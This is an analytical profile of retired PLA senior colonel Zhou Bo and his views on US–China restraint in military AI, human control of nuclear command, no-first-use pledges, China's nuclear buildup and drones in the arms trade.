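# Zhou Bo on US–China restraint in military AI and limits on AI in nuclear command

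## Who Zhou Bo is and where AI can enter nuclear command

Zhou Bo, born in Hubei province in 1963, is a retired senior colonel of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), a rank between colonel and major general. He is now a senior fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and writes frequently for Western newspapers. He believes that China and the United States should keep artificial intelligence (AI) out of key military areas, including nuclear weapons, and that they should lead in writing the rules for military AI. His remarks are short, so readers need to know his standing in China to judge their significance, and how a state comes to use a nuclear weapon to understand what they would forbid.

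### A career in military diplomacy

Zhou joined the armed forces in 1979 and first served in air force posts in the Guangzhou region, according to *Zhou Bo*, his profile on the CISS website. In 1993 he moved to the foreign affairs office of the defence ministry. He began there on South Asia and was on the team that negotiated with India over the border, according to the biography in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Zhou Bo* (1999). He was later deputy head of two of the office's bureaus, defence attaché in Namibia, and director of the ministry's Centre for Security Cooperation. In a June 2025 interview with The Wire China, he recalled leading a delegation to the Pentagon for talks on the South China Sea, where the two sides could not agree on how maritime law applied to them.

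All of this work concerned China's dealings with foreign armed forces. Neither biography lists a post in nuclear planning or in the Rocket Force, which holds China's land-based nuclear missiles, so nothing in his published career suggests that he has first-hand knowledge of Chinese nuclear command. But his interest in nuclear restraint dates back to at least late 1999, when he spent three months in Canberra as the first PLA visiting fellow at the Australian Army's think tank and wrote about India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests of May 1998. That paper, the Australian Army Research Centre's *South Asia*, treats disarmament as a matter of "how and when" and bases its answer on the two states' own interests. It calls for steps between India and Pakistan, between them and the rest of the world, and among all the nuclear powers.

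Zhou writes in *Should the World Fear China?* (2025) that he retired in 2020 after 41 years of service, 27 of them in the ministry. The book collects 102 essays and opinion pieces from 2013 to 2024, about half of them from the Hong Kong newspaper *South China Morning Post*. Its publisher, Hurst, gives the publication date as April 2025 (Hurst, *Should the World Fear China?*, 2025) and lists a second title, *Ten Myths About China*, on its author page (Hurst, *Zhou Bo*). In the introduction, Zhou names four policies he hopes China will keep as it grows stronger, including its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The book covers AI only briefly. The index of the Hong Kong edition lists eight pages for AI out of more than 450, five of them in the chapter on relations with the United States.

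From 2013 to 2019, Zhou was invited to speak at the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual defence forum in Singapore, as a member of the Chinese military delegation, according to CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to CNBC on Shangri-La Dialogue*. He continued in this role after retiring. His CISS profile still describes him as speaking "as a PLA delegate" there and at the Munich Security Conference, and he supervises foreign officers who study at the PLA's National Defence University. In May 2026, a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026) again named him as a member of China's delegation in Singapore.

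That delegation was made up of "experts and scholars", and the defence minister stayed away. Zhou himself called its level relatively low, and Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, questioned how representative and authoritative it was. Zhou also writes that the views in his book are "completely mine". When The Wire China asked him why senior PLA officers keep losing their posts, he said he was "just like you" and knew only what he read in the reports. It seems that the PLA is content to have him beside its officers abroad and that nobody in Beijing has to stand by what he says. His statements are therefore good evidence of what a person in that position can say in public, but poor evidence of what the Chinese government has decided and no evidence of how its nuclear forces work.

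The centre he joined and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, run an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and international security. It held its fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026).

### Nuclear command and the equipment behind it

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and authority by which a state decides on, orders and directs the use of its nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the sensors, networks and computers that inform those decisions and carry the orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once headed the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, complains that writers often conflate the two. He calls command and control the "ways" and NC3 the "means". US doctrine divides command and control into five functions: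 managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision.

No clear line separates nuclear command equipment from conventional equipment. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan adds that a "staggering" number of conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could.

Much less is public about China. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, relies largely on a 2024 study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute. By that account, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has authority over nuclear weapons. In a nuclear campaign, it would most likely send orders directly to the launch units, bypassing the joint headquarters that would run a conventional war.

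### One alert, step by step

Early warning is the detection of an incoming attack by satellites, radars and the software that processes their data. For example, an infrared satellite registers a hot plume over a rival's territory, and some minutes later a radar picks up an object climbing. AI could search these readings for faint signals that a tired operator would miss, and direct the radars. Analysts believe that China is building a layered network with over-the-horizon radars, warning satellites and radars for low-flying cruise missiles, and Saalman expects AI to help sift the data they collect. Such software can miss a real attack or report one where there is none. Nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack, so engineers must train the software on test launches and simulations, and an adversary who understands it may be able to feed it false signals.

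Next the software classifies the object as a satellite launch, a missile test, a conventional strike or a nuclear strike. Some Chinese scholars expect AI to help with this step. Saalman cites a 2018 CISS report, published before Zhou arrived there, which argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when rival states cannot guess each other's intentions. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely.

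Both may be right about the average case, but attacks are so rare that even an excellent classifier's alarms are hard to trust. In an invented example, a state's sensors register 1,000 harmless events a year, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack, which makes one false alarm every ten years. It recognises 99 real attacks out of 100. If the true chance of an attack in a given year is one in 1,000, the system raises about 0.001 real alarms a year and 0.1 false ones. When the screen shows an attack, the chance that it is real is about 1 per cent. An officer who knows only that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks might think the chance is 99 per cent. Automation bias does harm here because people tend to trust a machine too much, especially when they are under stress and short of time. In a grave crisis, the prior chance of attack is higher, so an alarm is more credible.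 Estimating how much higher requires a judgement about the other government's intentions, which radar data cannot settle.

Staff officers now prepare options for the leader. Decision support is software that sorts information or proposes options while a human keeps the decision. It could summarise the reports, check which forces are still intact, and draft possible replies with their likely consequences. US commanders want such help. General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", always subordinate to human authority. But if the software treats the label "nuclear attack" as a fact, it can turn a doubtful classification into three courses of action for the leader, none of which is to wait. Shanahan calls errors that spread from one connected system to the next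 cascading effects. In 2025 he judged large language models, the technology behind chatbots, too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people also trust an assistant more when it is usually right, and nobody can audit its reasoning in the middle of an alert.

At this step, the leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The principle of human control is that people, not AI, make this decision. Under a policy of launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, the leader may have only minutes to decide; in other cases, there may be days or weeks. Faster software at the earlier steps could give the leader more time. It could also leave less time if commanders come to expect an answer at machine speed, or if each side fears that the other's automated forces will move first. A leader who formally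 makes the decision but has four minutes, one source of information and a recommendation already prepared has less control than the principle suggests.

The last step is sending the order. AI could route the message around damaged networks or spot a forged command. It could also send the order or fire the weapon without a human instruction, which is the case people fear most. This step can fail if a false order gets through, a genuine one does not, or a cancellation arrives too late.

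Much of the outcome depends on how likely the leader thinks an attack is before a satellite detects anything. That judgment comes from weeks of ordinary intelligence, and AI may have sorted the images or written the summaries. Shanahan worries most about this influence because the people who make the nuclear decision may not know that AI has shaped what they believe. In the arithmetic above, a summary that overstated the threat would raise the prior chance of attack and so make a false alarm more convincing, even with no AI in the nuclear chain itself. Shanahan also describes a second danger from AI outside that chain. If AI lets one state track another's submarines and mobile launchers, the other may doubt that it could still carry out a second strike (a retaliatory attack by forces that survived the first) and may feel pressure to fire early.

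### Two meanings of keeping AI out

"No AI in nuclear command" can mean banning AI only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software may then monitor, classify and advise, as long as a person decides. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took this approach in their November 2024 statement. A commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, RSIS (2025), makes the same distinction, noting that the statement covers human control over the decision but not AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Such a rule is fairly easy to accept, since governments would give up something that few of them want. But because it changes so little, it does not reduce the risks of false alarms, misplaced trust and less time to decide.

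The phrase can also mean that AI is forbidden at every step, from the satellite to the launch order. Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, came close to this in a 2026 lecture at Tsinghua, where Zhou also spoke. Yang reported in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss listed keeping nuclear command and control strictly outside the reach of AI among the principles on which countries broadly agree. Even that wording is open to dispute, because a government could say that a warning radar is part of NC3 but not of command and control.

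US policy has taken a position between these two. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the choice itself to the warning and the options. But the promise still allows AI to be used in these actions as long as a human is involved. An officer could satisfy it by confirming what the software has already labelled, however little time he has to check.

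Zhou's colleague Sun Chenghao rejects the wider ban. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and proposes that the two countries break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for red lines they can both accept. A full ban is difficult partly because nobody outside the two governments knows how much AI it would have to remove. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. Eight months later, Yuan (2026) wrote that nuclear-armed states were doing so. Saalman lists an American NC3 system among those where AI may already be in use, but she relies on open technical, media and industry reports, and RSIS finds both countries opaque about such use. The later accounts are the better guide to the trend, but they cannot establish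 how far either state has gone.

Zhou does not specify which ban he means. In April 2024 he told the *South China Morning Post* that the two countries must ensure that AI is "not applied to key military areas, including nuclear weapons", in the wording of CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP*. Read literally, this would ban AI from far more than the launch decision, including the guidance software inside a missile, which Saalman reports for China's DF-26. But the sentence is his centre's summary of a long interview, and it does not specify a step in nuclear command.

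## From no first use to keeping AI out of nuclear weapons, 2023–2024

Zhou had argued for no first use in the *South China Morning Post* for two years before he told the newspaper in April 2024 that AI should stay out of nuclear weapons. No first use is a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in reply to an attack, usually a nuclear one. China made the pledge on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test. Zhou wants the United States, Britain, France and Russia to make it too.

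### Why he would limit use

Zhou (2024) set out the argument most fully in *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction*, published in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* in August 2024. He considers a ban impossible for now, because no nuclear-armed state has signed the 2017 United Nations treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. He considers cuts nearly impossible too. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals, and the United States then stopped sharing data under it. That November Russia also withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. Zhou concludes that governments can do more in the near term by controlling how they may use nuclear weapons than by limiting how many they have.

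Some of Zhou's articles set weapons numbers aside, but in *Nato and the West must heed Russia’s warnings to avoid nuclear holocaust*, an article about the war in Ukraine, he floated a treaty that would cap NATO's advantage in conventional weapons in Europe. In return, NATO could ask Russia to cut its nuclear stockpile. In April 2022, however, he called talk of nuclear disarmament "a fool's errand" in *World needs ‘no first use’ pledge by US, Nato and Russia* (Zhou, 2022).

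Zhou thinks a nuclear power gives up little by pledging no first use, since it keeps all its capacity to retaliate. The pledge he defines in his *Foreign Policy* essay is looser than China's, which rules out going first "at any time and under any circumstances". His version would permit a nuclear reply to an attack with any weapon of mass destruction. He also thinks American policy is already close to his proposal, because the Biden administration said in 2022 that it would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances". But Zhou himself had described that wording as a step back from Biden's earlier position, which was that American nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer a nuclear attack, so Washington had been moving away from what he proposed.

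The main American objection to a no-first-use pledge concerns allies. Zhou answers that nobody would dare launch a nuclear strike on an American ally, knowing what would follow. In *Ukraine war*, a September 2023 article for the *South China Morning Post*, Zhou (2023) argued that a North Korean nuclear attack on South Korea or Japan would be suicidal, and that fallout would make any victory on so small a peninsula meaningless. This argument covers nuclear attacks, to which the United States could still respond in kind under the pledge, but not conventional invasion. An ally that fears losing a conventional war may want the United States to keep the threat of using nuclear weapons first, which the pledge would remove. Zhou replies that American conventional forces can accomplish any mission without nuclear weapons, though in 2022 he also wrote that China was closing the gap in the western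 Pacific.

### Who would pledge, and in what order

In the 2023 article, Zhou proposes what he calls a short cut. China and the United States would first promise each other no first use, then Britain and France would join them, and finally Russia. China and Russia have had such a promise with each other since 2001.

For Europe, Zhou proposed separately that NATO promise, without waiting for Russia, never to use nuclear weapons against it first, and that it admit no more members after Sweden. In the 2024 essay, he made the halt to enlargement conditional on Russia adopting no first use. He had suggested a similar bargain in the *Financial Times* in October 2022. *China Can Use its Leverage with Russia to Prevent a Nuclear War* (Zhou, 2022) took as its model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade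 the island and secretly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey.

Zhou admits that Russia is the hardest case. He writes that its nuclear hints have partly worked in Ukraine, keeping NATO out of the fighting and leading Washington to restrict how Ukraine uses American weapons. He replies that the method depends on bluff, since a real nuclear strike could bring NATO into the war, which Moscow fears most. That gives Russia good reason not to carry out a strike, but little reason to give up a useful threat that has required little sacrifice. The real incentive for Russia in his plan is therefore the halt to NATO enlargement, and Ukraine and Georgia, two of the three countries he lists as waiting to join, would bear much of the burden.

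These views are consistent with Beijing's position. China put forward a no-first-use initiative in July 2024, a month before the essay, according to CGTN's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2024), the Chinese state broadcaster's interview with a retired PLA general. Zhou had been defending China's no-first-use policy since at least 2022, when it was almost sixty years old.

### The precedent of 1998

As evidence that two powers can lead the other three, Zhou cites the joint declaration by China and the United States in June 1998, a month after India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices, that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. In May 2000 all five powers said that their weapons were not aimed at one another or at any other state, which Zhou presents as a result of the 1998 declaration.

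Zhou calls the 1998 de-targeting declaration "largely a symbolic and unverifiable step". De-targeting changes the coordinates stored in a missile's computer, which outsiders cannot see and a crew can quickly replace. In 2022 he had argued that even symbolism is useful if it makes nuclear powers morally responsible for the security of others. The precedent shows that a declaration by two governments can grow into one by five within two years. But de-targeting required no change in what any of them might do in a war, while no first use would require the United States to withdraw a threat its allies rely on. Zhou himself describes no first use as a big step beyond de-targeting.

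A later declaration is less encouraging. In January 2022 the five powers agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and Zhou asks why they cannot then promise not to start one. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and soon began hinting at nuclear use.

### The doubt about Taiwan

Many American scholars doubt that China would keep its no-first-use pledge in a war over Taiwan. As Zhou reports their argument, if Chinese leaders attacked the island and failed with conventional forces, they might turn to nuclear weapons, and nobody could talk them out of it. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, suggests that Beijing may leave its decision open in case of a war that threatens the state's existence. Others point to China's weapons. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear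 Forces* (2021), a report to Congress, found that China was fielding more mobile and more accurate nuclear systems. *Lessons From the Cold War on Preventing a U.S.-China Arms Race*, an article on the website of the Luxembourg Forum, which works to prevent nuclear catastrophe, gives the pledge less credence now than when China's force was much smaller. Zhou resists that conclusion.

Zhou calls such doubts "not really tenable" and gives three reasons. China can honour the pledge more easily now than when it was weaker. Beijing has never spoken of using nuclear weapons against the people of Taiwan, whom it calls compatriots. And at semi-official talks in Shanghai in March 2024, the Chinese delegation told the Americans it was absolutely convinced China could win a conventional fight over the island.

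These reasons explain why China would not plan to use nuclear weapons first, but they do not address the doubt about what its leaders would do if the conventional fight went badly. The point about compatriots also does not apply to American ships and bases. Zhou's own account of Moscow's pledge weakens his argument. He wrote in 2022 that Leonid Brezhnev promised no first use in 1982 because Soviet conventional forces had the advantage in Europe, and that Russia dropped the promise in 1993 after its forces had decayed. Zhou argues that the United States can make the pledge because no mission is beyond its conventional forces, and that China can make it because it would win a conventional war over Taiwan. In a war between them, at least one of those beliefs would prove wrong, and the losing government's pledge would be the one in doubt.

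China's past conduct supports Zhou's argument better than its delegates' confidence does. China kept its no-first-use pledge through decades when its conventional forces were far weaker than either superpower's. But its nuclear arsenal was so small in those years that a first strike on a superpower would have been suicidal, so it gave up little by promising not to launch one. This record makes a planned Chinese first strike unlikely, though it doesn't show what leaders facing defeat over Taiwan would do.

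### The interview of April 2024

Zhou's clearest statement on AI and nuclear weapons appeared on 29 April 2024, between the two articles, in an interview mostly about the South China Sea, Taiwan and Ukraine. His centre, CISS, summarised him as saying that AI could play a key role in future conflicts. The printed text, South China Morning Post's *China used water cannon as 'deterrence' against Philippine coastguard* (2024), is more tentative. He said the PLA had learned from the war in Ukraine to keep pace with new technology, "including drones and maybe artificial intelligence one day". He did not think anyone, including the United States, had yet used AI directly in warfare, and he noted that soldiers in Ukraine were still digging trenches.

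The interviewer raised the subject of nuclear weapons, asking Zhou whether the two countries could give priority to preventing dangerous uses of AI there. Zhou said such talks would be difficult in the near future because the area was so sensitive, and the two governments had no official nuclear consultations. To start them, he said, either China would have to enlarge its arsenal drastically or the United States would have to cut its own massively, and neither was possible. Even so, he said that both countries needed to make an effort to keep "this kind of advanced AI" out of the most crucial military areas, including nuclear weapons, and that nothing mattered more than "absolute human control of the nuclear command and control system".

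Zhou's own words in the interview are narrower than the blanket exclusion in the summary. He specifies advanced AI and then mentions human control, which seems to be the purpose of the exclusion. He probably wants no machine to take over from people anywhere in nuclear command. He did not say whether software could still sort radar data or draft options for a leader, and the newspaper did not ask.

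According to CISS, Zhou also stressed the importance of military talks, but the interview connects those talks only loosely to AI. When the newspaper asked about the renewed dialogue between the two armed forces, he said he assumed it dealt mainly with dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. He recalled that Presidents Xi and Biden had agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to set up government talks on AI, without specifying whether the armed forces would take part. He thought military participation was "not entirely impossible in the long term".

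Progress came sooner than Zhou had expected. On 14 May 2024, two weeks after the interview, mid-level officials from the two countries met in Geneva for their first talks on AI risks. Harjani (2024), in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, wrote that neither side had aimed at a substantive outcome and suggested human control over nuclear weapons as an urgent subject for later rounds. In September, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding text that included a commitment to such control, but China did not join them, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Zhou had already endorsed the principle in public, before his government was willing to sign that version of it. In November, the two presidents affirmed the principle at a meeting in Lima. They did so without the change in arsenals that Zhou had thought necessary for nuclear talks,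 though agreeing on one point at a summit is far less than a negotiation.

### His other remarks on AI before 2025

There is very little else on record for these years. The Center for International Security and Strategy credits Zhou with more than 100 essays and opinion pieces in English, but no article of his devoted to AI is known from before 2025. Neither his *Financial Times* piece of October 2022 nor his *New York Times* essay of August 2021 mentions AI. The latter, *In Afghanistan, China Is Ready to Step Into the Void* (Zhou, 2021), is about Chinese interests after the American withdrawal. *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Speaks at Shangri-La Dialogue*, the centre's account of his interviews around the 2024 event, covers Ukraine, Taiwan and relations with Washington but not AI. No remarks by him on AI at the Munich Security Conference are known either.

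The earliest trace is from February 2021, when Zhou (2021), in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, urged the two armed forces to copy the professional contacts that Washington and Moscow had kept up as rivals. The subheading of the *South China Morning Post* article called for "strategic equilibrium" in cyber, AI and space, but an editor may have written it. Chan reported in *Would Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions escalating* that Zhou, in a later opinion piece, had asked both militaries to build confidence in new fields. Chan added that a former Pentagon official who had managed relations with the PLA was sceptical.

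His colleagues at CISS had given AI much more attention. CISS began studying AI's effect on national security in 2018, two years before Zhou retired from the armed forces. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the scholars in CISS's project with Brookings mostly prioritized governing AI-enabled weapons, especially autonomous ones. Zhou may have become interested in the subject through them, though he does not say so.

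Zhou's last known remark of the period dates from 8 October 2024, when he spoke online to the British branch of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists and others against nuclear weapons. His subject, according to the notice from Pugwash (2024), was China's call for a no-first-use agreement among the five powers. Williams, a disarmament campaigner, reports in *A Chinese Perspective on the Path to Nuclear Disarmament* that Zhou recommended that states "trust and verify" on nuclear weapons, AI, cyber and space. This is a listener's paraphrase and not wholly reliable, since Williams puts de-targeting after no first use, while Zhou's essay two months earlier put it before. The word "verify" is also unexpected, because Zhou had recommended "trust, but dialogue" at the Shangri-La Dialogue that June. His policy brief, *Trust but Talk*, proposes sixteen measures for coexistence, with permanent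 contact as a key one. If Williams heard him correctly, Zhou wanted stronger proof of restraint in AI than China and the United States had given each other in 1998.

### How the two proposals compare

Zhou does not connect his AI proposal with no first use. In the interview he raises no first use only at the end, after a question about China's warheads, and the *Foreign Policy* essay does not discuss AI. The similarities described here are inferred from reading the two proposals together. Both would restrict what governments may do with nuclear weapons without limiting how many they have. Both start with China and the United States, although he describes a way to extend only no first use to the other powers. Both also assume that rivals can agree on rules for how they act even when they cannot agree to reduce their arsenals.

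The two promises differ in what each side could check. If a state broke a no-first-use pledge, everyone would know within minutes. Williams reports Zhou calling such a pledge "clearly verifiable", which is true only in the sense that a breach would be obvious, since nobody can confirm beforehand that a government means to keep it. A state could break a promise to keep AI out of its nuclear command for years without any outsider noticing. Zhou defends symbolic promises on the grounds that they make governments morally responsible, but this defence is weaker when nobody can tell who has broken one.

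Affirming human control over nuclear weapons is also an easier promise for a government to make than no first use, which would require Washington to change what it tells its allies. The Luxembourg Forum article recommends leaving new technologies alone and working on mutual nuclear predictability. That advice favours the kind of assurance Zhou seeks through no first use and counts against a ban on AI.

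Launching on warning bears on both rules, a connection Zhou does not mention. A government that fires on warning believes it is retaliating, but if the alarm is false, it has used nuclear weapons first, even if it made its pledge sincerely. To be sure of keeping the pledge, its leaders would have to wait until a warhead had exploded. They could accept that delay only if enough of their own weapons would survive to retaliate. Waiting would also spare them from having to decide within minutes whether to trust a classifier's alarm.

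## A larger arsenal, drones and shared rules, 2025–2026

In June 2025 Zhou recommended that China enlarge its nuclear arsenal, three years after defending its policy of keeping the arsenal small. A government that intends to wait out a first strike needs enough weapons left afterward, and owning more is one way to ensure that. His known remarks on AI in 2025 and 2026 concern the arms trade and who should write the rules, and he did not repeat his call to keep AI out of nuclear weapons in them.

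### From a small arsenal to a larger one

Zhou had long explained China's military growth as a response to the United States. In the BBC's December 2021 article *Why China could win the new global arms race*, he called a bigger navy "critically important" for countering threats from the sea and complained of American "provocation in China's waters". He added that China would keep its basic policies even if it became much stronger. The BBC also reported a Pentagon forecast that China would probably have at least 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, which Chinese state media dismissed as "wild and biased speculation". The article did not quote Zhou on nuclear weapons or AI.

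In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Zhou told Singapore's *Straits Times* that China's stockpile of warheads was a small fraction of the American and Russian ones, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Interviewed by The Straits Times*. In this summary by his centre, China keeps its arsenal "small but effective, in a dynamic way", and its size depends on what potential adversaries do. That condition allows the arsenal to grow without a change of policy. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, finds the same principle in Chinese sources: since the 1960s, the size and shape of the force have followed the leaders' view of who the main adversary is.

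In his August 2024 *Foreign Policy* essay on no first use, Zhou wrote that Beijing could not stand by idly. He cited estimates of 410 and then 500 Chinese warheads, and an American projection of 1,500 by 2035.

He went further in June 2025, when The Wire China asked him whether Beijing expected the United States to defend Taiwan. He said nobody knew, but that the mainland's conventional strength was growing and Americans talked of losing war games against China. According to Zhou, this had led some Americans, including Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, to call for nuclear strikes in the Taiwan Strait. Zhou suggested that China increase its arsenal, short of parity with the United States, until Washington gave up "for good its illusion that it can win in a nuclear war". He said China should still keep its no-first-use pledge because "these are two separate issues".

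Zhou relies on the same principle he described in 2022, but he now draws a different conclusion from it because he sees a more dangerous adversary. He also argues openly for more weapons, while Chinese officials present their policy as unchanged. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 promised to keep nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security" and restated no first use.

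China was already building more nuclear warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later. They think it keeps most of them in storage, with perhaps up to 34 deployed. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields.

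Zhou sets a loose limit on the build-up and gives no number. He would have China stop when Americans no longer believed they could win, but Chinese planners have no reliable way to tell when that has happened. SIPRI estimates the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, so China could multiply its own almost sixfold before reaching parity. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian total, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

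American leaders have already renounced that belief, in the five-power statement of January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won. Zhou evidently doubts that the statement reflects how American strategists think. But his own proposals are largely declarations, which he has defended as useful even when symbolic. If he needs China to have several hundred more warheads before he can trust an American declaration, American officials can reasonably ask for more than China's word on no first use.

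China's build-up may also strengthen the American advocates of nuclear weapons it is supposed to discourage. SIPRI reports that they cite China's deployments when they call for new shorter-range weapons and more warheads on existing launchers. Schneider (2026) wrote in July, in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, that Washington had taken no action to increase its deployed weapons. But no treaty has barred it from doing so since New START expired in February 2026.

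In April 2024 Zhou thought official nuclear talks were out of reach, but a larger Chinese force might make them more likely. He told The Wire China, however, that reductions are impossible while the two countries start from different levels, and he does not want China to reach the American level. On his terms, talks could begin but could not produce cuts unless the United States reduced its arsenal first.

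### Whether numbers and no first use are separate

Zhou's two positions are logically compatible because a no-first-use pledge does not limit how many weapons a state owns. The pledge can even be a reason to build more weapons. In a hypothetical example, China wants 50 warheads to reach their targets in retaliation. If one in five of its warheads would survive a first strike, and half of the survivors would get past missile defences, it needs 500. If the enemy gets better at finding launchers and only one in ten survives, with missile defences unchanged, China needs 1,000 warheads to threaten the same retaliation.

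A *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that Chinese military researchers fear American AI could help locate and strike their country's missiles (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Missile defence affects the other fraction in the example, and the Trump administration plans a system called Golden Dome at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. Zhou made neither argument to The Wire China, where he spoke only of American thinking about Taiwan. But if the researchers are right, AI gives China a reason to build more warheads even if both countries keep it out of nuclear command. The rule Zhou proposed in 2024 would remove that pressure only if "key military areas" also covered the search for an enemy's missiles.

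The two issues are harder to separate in Washington, where officials judge China's intentions partly by the size of its arsenal. The Center for Global Security Research, a think tank at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, found in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) that China's growing force and lack of transparency had led some American officials to assume that Beijing had abandoned no first use and wanted parity. The center considered both possible but not necessarily most likely. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told the UN Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years.

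SIPRI's estimates do little to support Yeaw if he meant warheads. They show an increase of 20 during 2025, and China would have to add about 95 a year to reach even 1,000 by January 2030. But China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, according to Kristensen and Korda. Officials will therefore be more alarmed if they count silos rather than warheads, and China publishes too little to settle the matter. Zhou's statement that the arsenal should stop short of parity would reassure Americans more if his government disclosed its goal for the arsenal.

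Where China puts the new weapons also affects its pledge. An enemy can find silos by satellite and target them in advance. Kristensen and Korda believe that loaded silos, together with the early-warning system China is developing, would strengthen its ability to retaliate, because it could fire the missiles before the attack arrived. But launching on warning revives the danger that a false alarm leads China to fire first. Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to find, so leaders can wait longer. Silos have an advantage too, because an attacker must use warheads on every one, and enough might survive for China to retaliate after the explosions. The same number of extra warheads could therefore make the pledge easier or harder to keep, and Zhou has not said which kind of force he has in mind.

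Zhou connects the two issues when he discusses America's allies. He asked The Wire China why Japan would want a war with a powerful country that has nuclear weapons. In a podcast published in January 2026, he said that Japan and Australia would find it very difficult to decide on a direct confrontation with "a nuclear weapons state like China". Neither country has nuclear weapons. If both fully trusted China's pledge, China's nuclear arsenal would give them no reason to stay out of a conventional war over Taiwan.

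He may mean that the United States could use nuclear weapons first in such a war and that its allies would be caught in the exchange, which would be consistent with the pledge. He may also expect Tokyo and Canberra to doubt the pledge. Either way, he thinks China's nuclear weapons influence conventional war, and a larger arsenal would probably increase that influence. American planners who worry about it will probably consider the size of the arsenal and the pledge together.

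### Drones and the arms trade

Zhou's longest known answer about AI in this period came at the end of the January podcast, the Stimson Center's *Zhou Bo: What China Wants* (2026), a conversation about Donald Trump, Japan, Taiwan and Ukraine. The host, Peter Slezkine, asked whether AI was the foundation of state power or "the death knell of human civilization". Zhou said AI was already changing everybody's life and that people were not fully sure how it might evolve and make life unpredictable. He then turned to arms sales.

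Zhou expects the United States and China to dominate the international arms market. He said many countries will keep buying American weapons because they are reliable and tested in combat, and that allies must also buy them for political reasons. He said Chinese weapons are also reliable and that some have now been used in combat, citing drones in the Middle East and fighter aircraft in the war between India and Pakistan. He described both countries as "dominant in AI application" and said little is heard from Japan or Europe.

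Zhou bases his forecast about drones on how long it takes to build a modern air force. Indonesia is buying French Rafale fighters and Chinese J-10s. He guessed that Indonesia would wait five years for the Rafales and that its pilots would need another five to train properly. By then, he said, about one third of aircraft would probably be drones. He also pointed to an official Chinese video of a J-20, China's best fighter, flying in formation with an electronic warfare aircraft and a drone.

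The sales forecast is far from present conditions. Zhou ranked China fourth among exporters, behind the United States, France and Russia. *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), a digest of SIPRI data by the Indian exam-coaching company Vision IAS, puts Germany ahead of China as well. The United States had 42 per cent of exports and the top five countries together had 70 per cent, so China, as the smallest of the five, can have had no more than 7 per cent. It would have to overtake three European suppliers and multiply its share several times. Drones may help because they are quicker to deliver than crewed fighters, but a lead in AI does not guarantee a lead in exports, because governments also choose weapons for political reasons, as Zhou's own point about American allies shows.

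Zhou's view of AI in war had changed considerably since April 2024, when he still spoke of military AI as something for the future. In this answer, twenty-one months later, he assumed that drones would do more and more of the fighting and treated AI as a strength that China shares with the United States.

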